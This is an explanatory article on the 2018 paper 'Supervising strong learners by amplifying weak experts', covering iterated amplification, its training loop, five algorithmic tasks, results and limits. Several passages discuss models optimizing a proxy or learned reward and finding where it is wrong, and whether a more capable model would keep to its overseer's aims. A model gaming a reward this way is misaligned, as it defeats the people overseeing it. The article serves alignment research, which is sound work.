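# "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018): the first experiment on iterated amplification

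## The problem: training a model on tasks that people cannot judge

Iterated amplification is a method for training a model on questions that people cannot answer directly and whose answers they cannot check. People provide a way to split hard questions into easier ones, and the model learns from the answers that result. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published the first experiment on the method in October 2018, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Their model never saw correct answers to the full questions, but it learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, about as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Hand-written programs took the place of people in splitting the questions.

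The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 19 October 2018. Three days later, OpenAI described the work for a wider audience in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) and cautioned that the idea was in its "very early stages". In January 2019 Christiano reposted the abstract on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment (roughly, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want). The post became part of *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a sequence of essays on his research agenda that he had begun publishing on 29 October 2018.

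### Where a training signal comes from

A model learns from a training signal, which is a measure of how well it is doing, such as a correct label to compare with its output or a reward after an action. Machine-learning theory mostly takes this signal for granted, but OpenAI pointed out that it has to come from somewhere. A program can produce it when the goal is easy to compute, such as scoring a Go game or checking that a list of numbers is in order. For most practical tasks no such program exists, so a person either does the task for the model to copy or grades the model's attempts. Some tasks are too hard for a person to do or grade. The paper's term for these is "beyond human scale", and OpenAI's examples are designing a transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large computer network.

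People can often judge tasks they cannot do themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to do a backflip. A person may be unable to control its joints but still recognize a good backflip. The paper compares this with the difference in complexity theory between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Other tasks are hard even to judge, because an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second model might point out the flaw, but its criticism could also be flawed, as could any criticism of that criticism.

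Suppose a city wants a model to judge which of two designs for a public transit system is better. The paper's appendix describes two direct ways to train one. The city could collect human judgments on pairs of designs and train the model to imitate them, but on such a complex question those judgments may be far from the best available, and the model would copy their faults. Or the city could record how transit systems perform over the long run and train the model to predict that, but each new data point would take ten years to collect.

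One alternative is to replace the real goal with a number that is available sooner, such as riders' satisfaction in a survey. A design can raise that number by serving people better, but also by favoring the riders who fill in surveys or by saving on maintenance whose absence nobody will notice for years. The harder a model optimizes the number, the more likely it is to find designs that raise it without serving people better. Ajeya Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, writes that a proxy can be almost right and still have an optimum that is disastrous by people's actual values. Training a model to imitate people reduces this danger because the model stays within the range of known human behavior, but it also stops the model from becoming much better than the people it imitates. Christiano's scheme is an attempt to avoid both problems.

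### Amplification and distillation

A planner who cannot compare two transit systems at a glance can still break the comparison into smaller questions. In the paper's example, the planner asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what risks each one carries. Usefulness splits into the needs of particular routes and groups of riders, a forecast of capacity and use, and general performance such as delays and waiting times. Cost splits into construction, maintenance, non-financial effects on the city, and how to trade money now against money later. Someone also has to decide how to weigh shorter waits against disruption to a neighborhood. The authors hoped that the model would learn these value judgments along with the factual ones.

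The split into subquestions doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do only ten percent better than one copy alone, the single copy can still learn from their joint answer. The split also doesn't have to be the best way to find the answer, because its purpose here is to define the task. If there were an independent measure of which transit system was better, an engineer could have a computer search for the predictor that scored highest, without using subquestions. There is no such measure here, so the only available definition of a good answer is the way a person breaks the question up and puts the pieces back together.

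Iterated amplification depends on OpenAI's assumption that people can identify clear, smaller parts of a task they cannot do whole, and that they can do the smallest parts themselves. For example, someone defending a network could split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest parts would be questions a person can answer, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

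In amplification, a person, H, answers a question with the help of several copies of a model, X. H breaks the question up, gives each part to a copy and combines the answers. This arrangement is written Amplify^H(X) in the paper. In Cotra's example, H is a personal assistant who has one copy of X find a time for the weekly team meeting, another choose the client's lunch and another balance the client's budget. H makes better decisions this way than alone, but every question takes many calls to X as well as H's own time. Distillation avoids these extra calls and H's time by training X to give, in a single pass, the answer that Amplify^H(X) reached. H can then work with the improved X, which makes the amplified system better again and gives X a new target. Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), repeats these two steps.

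Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) explain the induction in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Let T₀ be the tasks easy enough for people to answer, and let T₁, T₂ and so on be classes of tasks, each slightly harder than the last. Once X can do everything in Tₙ₋₁ in one pass, amplification solves a task in Tₙ by splitting it into tasks from Tₙ₋₁, and distillation trains X on the solutions until it can do Tₙ in one pass too. X would eventually be able to do the tasks in any class if every distillation were perfect and people could split every task in Tₙ into tasks from Tₙ₋₁. Evans and colleagues call the second condition a strong assumption.

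The paper's toy example is long multiplication. 384 × 19 can be split into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, then into 300 × 10, 300 × 9, 80 × 19 and 4 × 19, and so on down to single digits and multiplication by ten. Splitting every question all the way down can take a number of calls that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If the model X has learned in earlier rounds to compute products like 84 × 19 in one pass, one level of splitting is enough.

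The same example shows a limit of distillation. A small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one pass, even from correct answers, and X has to learn from answers that it helped produce, some of which are wrong. In general, no model can compress an exponentially large tree of calls into a single call. Distillation can at best produce a useful approximation, though in some domains the approximation may be very good.

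### The tree of people

Christiano's idealized picture of what the process approximates involves no machine learning. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first published in January 2016, Christiano (2018) imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting copies of himself, who consult further copies, forming a very large tree of people who each split a question and pass on the parts. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano considered it the best precise specification he had of a person's enlightened judgment, though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

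One reader, Richard_Kennaway, asked how the recursion stops, since a Hugh who always consults the machine would create an endless chain of Hughs who do no work. Another, Vaniver, replied that it depends on Hugh's policy. If Hugh answers what he can and splits only the questions that are too complicated, his copies get simpler questions and return their answers to him. For example, a Hugh who could prove a mathematical conjecture given three lemmas might send each lemma to a copy, who might return a proof or ask for further lemmas.

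If the questions do not get smaller, the definition of HCH can have a whole class of solutions. A commenter called cousin_it suggested a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into passing on the same answer. A tree filled with that answer satisfies the definition. Christiano agreed that this can happen and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions.

How much such a tree could accomplish can only be guessed. Cousin_it proposed ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to ask, for a total of a little over a billion person-days. Christiano guessed that this is roughly what it takes to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with some strengthening of the model, and added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it was also less optimistic, arguing that one day, the most anyone in the tree has, is too short even to become fluent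 in calculus. They disagreed about whether hard thinking can be divided into short pieces at all, or whether some of it has to be done by one person over a long time.

Training builds the tree one level at a time. In an example from a commenter on Cotra's post, H always consults two copies of X, and X starts out useless. After n rounds of perfect imitation, X imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds. If the process converged, X would give exactly the same answers as Amplify^H(X), which is the equation that defines HCH, with X in place of Hugh's machine. A real X falls short of this ideal because a system made of a predictor's guesses can be no more capable than the predictor.

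### Expert iteration, debate and reward inference

Game-playing programs had already used a slow procedure to teach a fast model. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named this technique expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. The expert is a tree search, which examines many continuations before it picks a move. The apprentice is a neural network that learns to pick the same moves without searching, and its predictions then guide the next search toward promising moves. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this as a version of approximate policy iteration. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and each round of expert iteration improves it by looking several steps ahead instead of one.

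DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero has the same structure. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an essay from October 2017, Christiano explained that the program learns two functions: p predicts which move it will end up choosing, and v predicts who will win. The program chooses each move using 1,600 steps of tree search guided by both functions, then trains p to predict the search's result directly. The search is the amplification step, and training p is the distillation step. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from random play and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

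AlphaZero was given only the rules of these games, but the rules determine who wins, so it had a known objective from the start, and search improved the policy against that objective. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei gave their model no such objective. It is defined only by how H splits questions and recombines the answers. OpenAI wrote that expert iteration reinforces a training signal that already exists, whereas iterated amplification builds one up from scratch. "From scratch" slightly overstates the difference, since the method needs correct answers to the smallest questions and an H who knows how to combine them.

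Without an objective like winning at Go, a model that consults copies of itself about transit policy gets no outside correction partway through. Even a simulated Go game between two players who move at random ends with a winner, and that result moves the program's estimates closer to the truth. In the comments under the AlphaGo Zero essay, Christiano conceded that AlphaGo Zero is in this sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the motivation for the experiments.

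Debate, which Christiano and Amodei had proposed with Geoffrey Irving earlier in 2018, addresses the same tasks. Two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each trains to win. As Irving and colleagues describe it, a single debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, on the theory that strong opponents will steer toward the point that decides the matter. Amplification has H combine answers from many branches. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they considered the two roughly equivalent in theoretical power. They thought debate had one advantage, that it still works when no person could find the right subquestions, because the opposing model has to find them. In the version of amplification used in "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts", the subquestions come from H.

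Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would explain people's observed behavior. Leike and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that this can be a clumsy way to find out what someone wants. For example, it is far easier to ask for coffee at eight every morning than to make it at eight for several days while a machine observes. In amplification, H states judgments directly and X is trained to reproduce them, so there is no need to infer what H wants from H's behavior.

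That backward step is hard in principle as well as in practice. Many reward functions fit the same behavior, including one that gives every outcome zero reward, which makes any behavior optimal. People also make mistakes, so someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone cannot determine which combination of goals and planning ability produced it, even with a preference for simple explanations. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers agents that do not discount future rewards exponentially, which behavioral research suggests is true of people. It shows that for such agents, inverse reinforcement learning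 in general cannot recover enough about the reward function to identify the best policy.

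## The training loop, step by step

In principle amplification and distillation take turns, but in the program that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* they run at the same time. The program also trains a second model, H', to imitate H, so that H has to split far fewer questions. Four processes run in parallel:

1. The program draws a question Q, and H answers it with X's help. H asks a subquestion Q₁, gets an answer A₁, asks Q₂, and so on up to Qₖ, then gives a final answer A. The program stores the exchange as a transcript, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
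2. H' learns from the transcripts to predict H's part in them, which is the subquestions and the final answer.
3. The program draws more questions. H' takes H's place and answers them with X's help, and the program keeps each question together with its final answer.
4. X learns from these pairs, by supervised learning, to get from the question to the answer in one pass.

X's training data therefore comes from H' working with X, not from H directly, so it takes no more of H's time however many questions the program draws. Each answer requires between three and ten calls to both models. X trains on each question-answer pair about ten times before the program discards it, so producing a pair takes about as long as training on it.

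The program supplies correct answers only to primitive subquestions, which ask for a single fact about the problem. It answers these immediately, without calling X. H' has to build every other training answer from these facts and X's current answers to other subquestions.

H' needs continual updating because H's next move depends on X's previous answer, and X keeps changing. Early in training X answers at random, so the transcripts mostly show H responding to random answers. In the shortest-path task, for example, H asks X for the first step of a path, checks whether that step is possible, and returns "?" if it isn't. An H' trained only on early transcripts would have seen few cases where the check succeeds. H' still has a much easier job than X because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, and some thousands of calls to H were enough.

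### A worked example

One of the five tasks is permutation powering. A permutation σ rearranges a set of numbers, and σᵖ(x) is where x ends up after p applications of σ. H breaks the problem down by halving the power. For an even power, σ²ᵖ(x) = σᵖ(σᵖ(x)), so H asks X for σᵖ(x), then asks for σᵖ of the answer. An odd power needs one more application of σ at the end, which H can look up because it is a primitive question.

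Let σ send 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on up to 8, which goes back to 1. To find σ¹³(1), H asks X for σ⁶(1) and gets 7, asks X for σ⁶(7) and gets 5, then looks up σ(5) to get the answer, 6. The pair "σ¹³(1), 6" can go into X's training data.

At the start of training this fails, because X's answer to σ⁶(1) is a random guess. But H can find σ³(1) without X, by looking up three single steps from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. Once H' has learned the rule, the training answers for squares and cubes are correct, and X learns them. H' can then get σ⁶(1) by asking X for σ³(1) = 4 and σ³(4) = 7. The answers for thirteenth powers become reliable enough for X to learn from only after it has learned sixth powers from answers like this one.

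The program draws both high and low powers from the beginning, although OpenAI described this progress as a series of stages, from small tasks to slightly larger ones. Early in training, X learns from wrong answers to the hard questions, and better answers replace them as X improves. The size of the permutation follows a separate schedule, growing from 8 elements to 64, and ordinary supervised learning needed that schedule too.

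This works only if the program also draws the questions that H will need as subquestions. If sixth powers never came up in training, X would keep guessing at them and get all thirteenth powers wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore sorted the powers into five ranges (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63), and the program picks a range at random, then a power within it. Halving a power always leads to the range below, or to a single application of σ, so training covers every subquestion. If the program drew powers evenly from 2 to 63 instead, more than half would fall in the top range and only about 3% would be the squares and cubes that all the higher powers depend on.

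The right mix of questions is easy to work out for permutations. In a realistic application, someone would start from the questions people care about, then have to anticipate their subquestions, the subquestions of those, and how often each should come up. The mix also affects how X divides its limited capacity among the questions.

Later theory gives some support to training on easy and hard questions together. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a related task, in which a model applies a long chain of permutations, half of them given in the input and half hidden. It proves that if the training data contains only full-length chains, a broad class of learning methods, a stand-in for the usual way of training neural networks, needs a number of examples or computing steps that grows exponentially with the length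 of the chain. If the data also includes shorter chains, the number needed grows only polynomially, whether the short chains come first or all lengths are mixed from the start. The theorem does not apply directly to the 2018 experiment, because it assumes the model is given correct answers at every length, and because permutation powering has no hidden permutations.

### How errors travel

To get σ¹³(1) right, X has to answer two questions about sixth powers correctly. If X wrongly gives 3 for σ⁶(1), H then asks for σ⁶(3), and even a correct answer to that question leads to 2 instead of 6. H cannot detect the error because it cannot check a sixth power itself.

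Suppose X is right 99% of the time about squares and cubes, errors are independent, and X copies everything above that level perfectly. Each further level needs two correct subanswers, so accuracy falls to 98% for powers from 4 to 7, then to 96%, 92% and 85% for powers from 32 to 63. An answer at that last level depends on 16 answers about squares and cubes, and 0.99¹⁶ is about 0.85. A real X would also make mistakes in copying.

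Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for each range of powers. In general, the amplified system soon gets nearly every square and cube right, because it needs no help from X. X trails the amplified system at every level, which they attribute to X being trained to imitate that system. The amplified system is in turn slightly less accurate at each level than X is at the level below, because it needs several correct answers from X at once. Amplification and distillation therefore each lose a little accuracy at every step up. The curves also have a sawtooth pattern because accuracy drops each time the program makes the permutations larger, which it does whenever X reaches 85% accuracy on its training pairs.

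The losses need not be permanent, because X continues to practice squares and cubes while it learns higher powers. As it makes fewer errors on these, its answers for all higher powers improve. The program also discards old pairs, so a wrong answer from an early version of X does not stay in the data for long.

Training can collapse when a model's errors build up. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained small models on correct answers to easy problems and then, over repeated rounds, on their own answers to gradually harder ones. This took one model from adding 16-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers, with the digits written in reverse. But in multiplication, a model that started with numbers of up to five digits got only 13.7% of six-digit problems right after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues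 call this failure an "error avalanche", in which mistakes at one length spoil the training data for the next.

Lee and colleagues also added wrong answers to the addition data to see how many would make training fail. Training worked up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Below it, the models tended to memorize the wrong answers as exceptions and still learn the general rule. That is encouraging for amplification, where X also has to learn from partly wrong data. But their models had no H to split the problems, so they had to generalize slightly beyond what they had already learned in every round, and the thresholds may not apply to amplification.

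For multiplication, they trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. This raised the accuracy of the training answers for five-digit by six-digit products from 31% to 93.3%. Instead of voting, the 2018 program relied on H's own checks, such as the one that produces "?" in the shortest-path task, but H has no comparable check in permutation powering.

### The network

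X is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It receives the problem as an unordered set of facts, which Christiano and colleagues call the context. For a permutation of 64 numbers, the context contains 64 facts, each about where one number goes. Six layers encode the context, and three more use the encoding to answer questions.

Most of the computation goes into processing the context, so the program encodes each context once and reuses the result for many questions (64 or 128 by the end of training) and for the subquestions that come up during amplification. This made training about ten times faster.

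H' never receives the whole context. It receives only the question, the subquestions so far and their answers, and it can copy symbols from any of them. In the example above, H' receives the question about the 13th power of 1 and the subanswers 7, 5 and 6, but it is not told where σ sends 2. It doesn't need to be, because the rule for splitting the question is the same for every permutation. H works under the same restriction, which matters for the intended use with people. Someone could split a question about a hundred-page design document without reading all of it, by asking about one part at a time, though X would still have to process the whole document.

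X learns from answers that it helped to produce, so one bad update can damage the next batch of training data, which can then make X worse. To dampen this effect, the program generates answers with a copy of X instead of the latest version. The copy's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are an average over roughly the last 1,000 batches, and a full run has 100,000 to 200,000. Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method whose targets also include the model's own estimates, uses a slowly changing copy of the network for a similar reason. In early experiments, the averaging seemed to make training more stable and did not slow learning much.

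### What X learns in place of the tree

Questions are split into subquestions only to make training data. After training, X answers a question without subquestions, and nothing in the training requires it to follow H's method internally. Christiano and colleagues expected that in general it would not, and they counted this as an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

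A model could also compute powers of a permutation in several other ways. In the example, applying σ eight times returns every number to its starting place, so σ¹³ equals σ⁵, and a model that could recognize the cycle would need no power above the fifth. A model could also compute σ², σ⁴, σ⁸ and so on for every number at once. Wang and colleagues show that, for their chains of permutations, a Transformer can do something like this with about one more layer than there are doublings. A chain of 64 would take seven layers, and X has nine, though their network is different and much wider. Christiano and colleagues did not report a test of which method X had learned.

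A different method may also fail on different questions. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers to write out every step of a simple process, such as keeping a running total that wraps around like a clock, and then gradually removed the steps from the training data until the models gave the answer directly. The models could learn to do this with far fewer layers than there were steps, which suggests they had found shortcuts. But as more steps were removed, the models became less accurate on inputs sampled differently from the training data. If the same holds for X, its agreement with the amplified system on familiar questions is weak evidence about how it will answer unfamiliar ones.

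Whatever method X learns has to fit into one pass. If H split σ⁶³(x) all the way down, the tree would end in 63 separate lookups, and each further binary digit in the power would double that number. Evans and colleagues raise the objection that a single call cannot in general reproduce an exponentially large tree, and reply that an approximation can be good enough. Their example is AlphaZero, whose network plays imperfectly but impressively by human standards, and is formidable when combined with a search.

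X lacks the outside correction that AlphaZero gets from the results of its games. Evans and colleagues expected approximation errors to be larger on inputs unlike the training data, and to cause harm both during and after training. They suggested training X to estimate the reliability of its answers, so that it can answer directly when it is likely to be right and the slower amplified system can answer otherwise.

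Some tasks, though, cannot be approximated even roughly. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long its input. The same is true of any procedure that runs it a fixed number of times. For one task, multiplying together a list of elements from a group of 60 permutations, they conclude that such a procedure can do no better than guess once the list is long enough. Consistent with this, their small Transformers handled short lists without intermediate steps but failed on longer ones, and adding layers only increased the length at which they failed.

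The 2018 experiment does not conflict with this, because its problems stopped at size 64. But the result limits how much the amplified system can help as a fallback. Splitting a question once still takes a fixed number of calls, at most ten to each model, so on large enough problems of this kind the amplified system would do no better than X alone. To avoid this, H' would have to split the question into more levels as the problem grew. Another option is to let X write out its intermediate steps before it answers. The models that He and colleagues trained to do this solved lists of every length they tried.

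## The five tasks, the results and the limits of the test

Christiano and colleagues tested this training loop on five tasks, including permutation powering. Each task has a fast algorithm that, in OpenAI's words, "we pretend we don't know". H has only a rule for building an answer out of smaller ones. In the table, N is the size of the problem, and the rules for union find and shortest path are simplified.

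| Task | Context | Question | How H splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ of N elements | What is σᵏ(x), for k from 2 to 63? | Halve the power and apply it twice, with one more σ if k is odd |
| Sequential assignments | A function f of two numbers from 1 to 8, and N definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x; if it is f(y, z), ask for y and z, then look up f |
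| Wildcard search | A function f that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six bits, with N non-zero values | What is the sum of f over all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1*0`? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums |
| Union find | N vertices forming √N separate trees, each with one labeled vertex | What is the label in x's tree? | Ask for a vertex y on the path from x to the labeled vertex, then for the label in y's tree |
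| Shortest path | A directed graph with N vertices and 2N edges | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first vertex z on the path, then for the distance from z to y, and add 1 |

Besides asking X, H can look up single facts, such as the definition of one variable or whether an edge joins two vertices. In the two graph tasks, H can also look up a random neighbor of a vertex.

Following any of these rules all the way down would be slow. In sequential assignments with 64 variables, eight start with fixed numbers, and each of the others is computed by applying f to two random earlier variables. Tracing a variable back to the fixed numbers can double the number of questions at every step, and many of them are repeats. An ordinary program would avoid the repeats by computing the variables in order and storing each value. In wildcard search, every wildcard doubles the number of strings whose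 values must be added up, so a pattern of six wildcards takes 64 lookups.

### The shortest-path rule

Halving a power or filling in a wildcard always leaves an easier question. The shortest-path rule is different because H sometimes asks X the very question that H is trying to answer. The rule has two parts, one for distances and one for first steps. To find the distance from x to y:

1. If there is an edge from x to y, H answers 1.
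2. Otherwise H asks X for the first vertex on the path from x to y. If x has no edge to that vertex, H returns "?".
3. H asks X for the distance from that vertex to y and adds 1.

To find the first vertex on the path from x to y:

1. H asks X this same question and gets a guess, z.
2. H gets another candidate, w, either by asking X again or by looking up a random neighbor of x. It chooses between these at random.
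3. H checks whether x has an edge to z and to w. If it has an edge to only one of them, H returns that one. If it has an edge to neither, H returns a random neighbor of x.
4. If x has an edge to both, H asks X how far each is from y and returns the closer one. (The published rule has "from z" here, which must be a misprint for y.)

Suppose x has edges to a and b. An edge leads from b directly to y, but the route from a to y takes three steps. X currently predicts a as the first step from x to y, and H draws b as the random neighbor. H then queries X for the distances from a and b to y. X probably gives the correct distance of 1 for b, because H can find that answer with a single lookup and X learns such answers early. If X also gives a larger distance for a, H returns b as the first step, and that answer goes into X's training data. With b as the first step, H can work out that the distance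 from x to y is 2.

H often returns the guess X already had, but X can still learn as long as the rule sometimes finds a better first step. Each problem uses a new graph, so X has to learn a method that works across graphs. Evans and colleagues compare the rule to a standard dynamic-programming method, which finds the shortest path by trying every possible last step. H compares only two candidates at a time, which keeps the number of calls small but spreads the search over many rounds of training.

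Although the rule refers back to its own question, the lookups prevent wrong answers from supporting each other, at least where a path exists. The definition of HCH lacks this protection, since a "universal answer" would satisfy it. Suppose X gave a number for every such distance and its answers fitted the rule. If X gave 5 as the distance from x to y, it would have to give 4 as the distance from some neighbor of x, 3 from a neighbor of that vertex, and so on down to a vertex with an edge to y, so a path of length 5 would exist. If there were also a shorter path, H's comparisons would favor the neighbor on that path, and 5 would not fit the rule. The correct distances are therefore the only answers that fit, though training may still fail to reach them.

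### The curriculum and the test set

All five tasks follow the same schedule as permutation powering, with problems growing from size 8 to size 64 as X reaches 85% accuracy on its training pairs. The program leaves "?" out of that figure, because X can learn to predict "?" without learning the task. The training answers come from the amplified system, so the schedule needs no ground truth. At any point, half of the problems are at the current maximum size, and the program draws the sizes of the rest from a power law between 8 and that maximum.

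Christiano and colleagues tested the models on separate problems with known correct answers. A third of these had size 8, a third had size 64, and the rest were spread evenly in between. This mix shows progress throughout training, but it can make a model look better than it is on hard problems. A model that got everything right below size 64 and 70% right at size 64 would score 90%. But Christiano and colleagues write that the curves look much the same, with similar maximum accuracies, when they test only on the hardest problems reached so far.

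### The comparison with supervised learning

On all five tasks, X learned almost as quickly from the amplified system's answers as a model did from the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues describe the difference as "at worst a modest slowdown" in training steps. Producing the answers also roughly doubled the computation per question, but this ran in parallel with training, so it added no wall-clock time. The paper plots accuracy over the course of training but has no table of final scores.

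The aim was to use less information than supervised learning and match its results, not surpass them. Without correct answers to learn from, X could have converged on wrong ones, or training could have become unstable, as Christiano had feared. The curves are good evidence that neither happened on these tasks.

The results are weaker evidence about how useful amplification is compared with other ways to use the same information, because the supervised model learned from answers alone and never saw how H split a question. When planning a later experiment on school mathematics, Evans and colleagues suggested adding a supervised model that learns to produce both the answer and the split. This would help show how much of the benefit comes from having the splits and how much from the amplification loop. The 2018 paper has no such comparison.

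### How many questions H answered

A person would eventually take the role of H, so Christiano and colleagues counted how often the program consulted it. Sequential assignments took 6,000 oracle calls, permutation powering 7,000, wildcard search 10,000, union find 20,000 and shortest path 24,000. (The paper's list of these counts calls sequential assignments "expression evaluation".) Union find and shortest path, the two graph tasks, probably needed more calls because they involve several kinds of question and their rules have more branches. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labeled examples.

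If each call took a person one minute, 24,000 calls would take 400 hours. Ten million labels at the same speed would take more than 80 working years, even if the person could work out the right answers.

These figures count only the oracle calls to H, while X's training pairs come from H'. They are therefore consistent with the curves, which show X training on far more than tens of thousands of questions, although a reader who commented on Christiano's repost of the abstract thought the two conflicted. According to the paper's appendix, a training run has 100,000 to 200,000 batches of 50 contexts each, with 64 or 128 questions per context by the end. At that rate X would see between 320 million and 1.3 billion questions, though the real total is lower because the early contexts are smaller. X trains on each pair about ten times, so a rough estimate is tens of millions of different pairs,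 or perhaps around a hundred million in the longest runs. X therefore needs about as much data as the supervised model, but H supplies very little of it directly.

The counts also leave out the primitive questions, which the program answers by looking them up in the context, even after H' has taken over from H. These lookups take almost no effort in the experiments, but in a real application people would have to show the model how to answer the smallest questions, such as whether a line in a log file is suspicious, in addition to demonstrating the splits.

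Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls to H, and thought that imitating H might take a high-quality language model. They still expected learning to split questions to be much easier than learning whole tasks, because splitting a question with X's help is easier than answering it alone. The work itself is easier with X's help, since anyone who can answer alone can ignore X, but this doesn't establish how many examples a model needs to imitate that work. In the experiments, H' had to learn a few lines of program that apply unchanged to every problem, whereas a planner's way of splitting a question about transit may depend on the city, the budget and the previous answer.

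### What the experiment simplified

Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications, the most important being that a program replaced a person. They write that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can split interesting real tasks into parts, or on whether a model could learn to imitate the messy way people do it. The program also never made mistakes, so any errors in X's training answers came from X or H'.

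*Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, a follow-up, looked at what happens when the overseer makes mistakes. It reports that X became more reliable than the amplified system that trained it. This may be because random mistakes have no pattern for X to copy. A person's mistakes often do have a pattern, which X could learn. The follow-up used a very small model and short training runs, and its author warned that it offered few insights.

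Another simplification is that a computer can work out the right answers to all five tasks. This let Christiano and colleagues run the experiments with few resources and measure how well X did. X never trained on the correct answers, but the researchers used them to help design the system. They chose the learning rate and other optimizer settings in early experiments with supervised learning, and they added a component to the network because it improved results there. Nobody could run such experiments for a task beyond human scale.

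X also learned by copying the amplified system's answers. For many important applications, Christiano and colleagues expected instead to train a reward function on the amplified system's judgments, then train X to maximize that reward. The method would need this change for one of the paper's main examples, designing a transit system, which its table of example problems lists under reinforcement learning. The change brings back the danger of proxies, because a model searching for high reward may find the cases where the reward is most mistaken and so make larger errors than a model that copies slightly wrong answers. None of the five tasks could show whether amplification produces a reward that stays reliable when a model is trained to maximize it, and none had a tempting proxy to compare it with.

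The last simplification on the list is that the experiments started with a suitable mix of questions, such as the five ranges of powers for permutations. In wildcard search, each pattern had from one to six wildcards, with each number equally likely. Each split removes one wildcard, so X was also trained on the kinds of questions that came up as subquestions. Random questions were enough for sequential assignments and the two graph tasks. These easy solutions depend on knowing in advance exactly which subquestions H will ask.

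Another limit, which Evans and colleagues point out, is that each task had its own model, trained from scratch. When H splits a shortest-path question, it asks about paths and distances in the same graph. But splitting a question about a transit system produces questions about construction costs, travel habits and interest rates, and a single X would have to answer them all. "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" notes that X must learn a broad enough set of tasks to be a useful assistant. The experiments do not show whether learning to answer one kind of question helps or hinders X on another.

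Finally, the experiments measured only whether X's answers were correct. The method is meant to teach a model what people want as it becomes more capable, but adding two sums or comparing two distances requires no value judgment. X also could not act on any aim of its own, since it could only output a few symbols. A high score on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a more capable X, trained in the same way, would keep to H's aims.

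### The case that people can split real tasks

The method depends on whether a person can coordinate several copies of X so that they do better together than one copy would. Christiano and colleagues left a convincing demonstration of this to future work, but they gave reasons to think it is possible. They compared coordinating the copies to organizing a team of people, and argued that the copies should be easier to organize.

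H and copies of X working together have to do only a little better than X alone, since X can learn even from a small improvement. The shortest-path task supports this to some extent, because H often adds nothing to X's guess and X still learns. But whenever H does compare two routes, the comparison is exact as long as X's distances are right. By contrast, a person's advice on a transit plan might help on average and still make some answers worse. The gain also has to exceed what X loses when it learns to produce the amplified answer in one pass, and this has to remain true as X improves. The experiments do not show how small a gain would be enough.

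Copies of X can also work one after another, so the method can handle tasks whose parts cannot all be done at the same time. Permutation powering tests this, because H cannot ask its second subquestion until X has answered the first. However, the chains in the experiments are short, with at most ten calls to X for each answer, and H never has to revise a plan halfway through a long project.

Their other reason is that a manager of people must handle office politics and conflicting interests, whereas copies of X are trained only to solve the problem they are given. In the experiments this was true almost by definition. With more capable models it is an assumption about what training produces, and even if it holds, a team can fail without any conflict of interest. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies cooperative teams of AI agents that have each gone through alignment training. It focuses on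 one way such teams can fail, diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. It reaches a similar conclusion to Naumov and Tao (2025), who concluded that giving a single agent authority over the outcome can prevent this. In amplification H always decides the final answer, which may help in the same way, but H often cannot check what the copies report.

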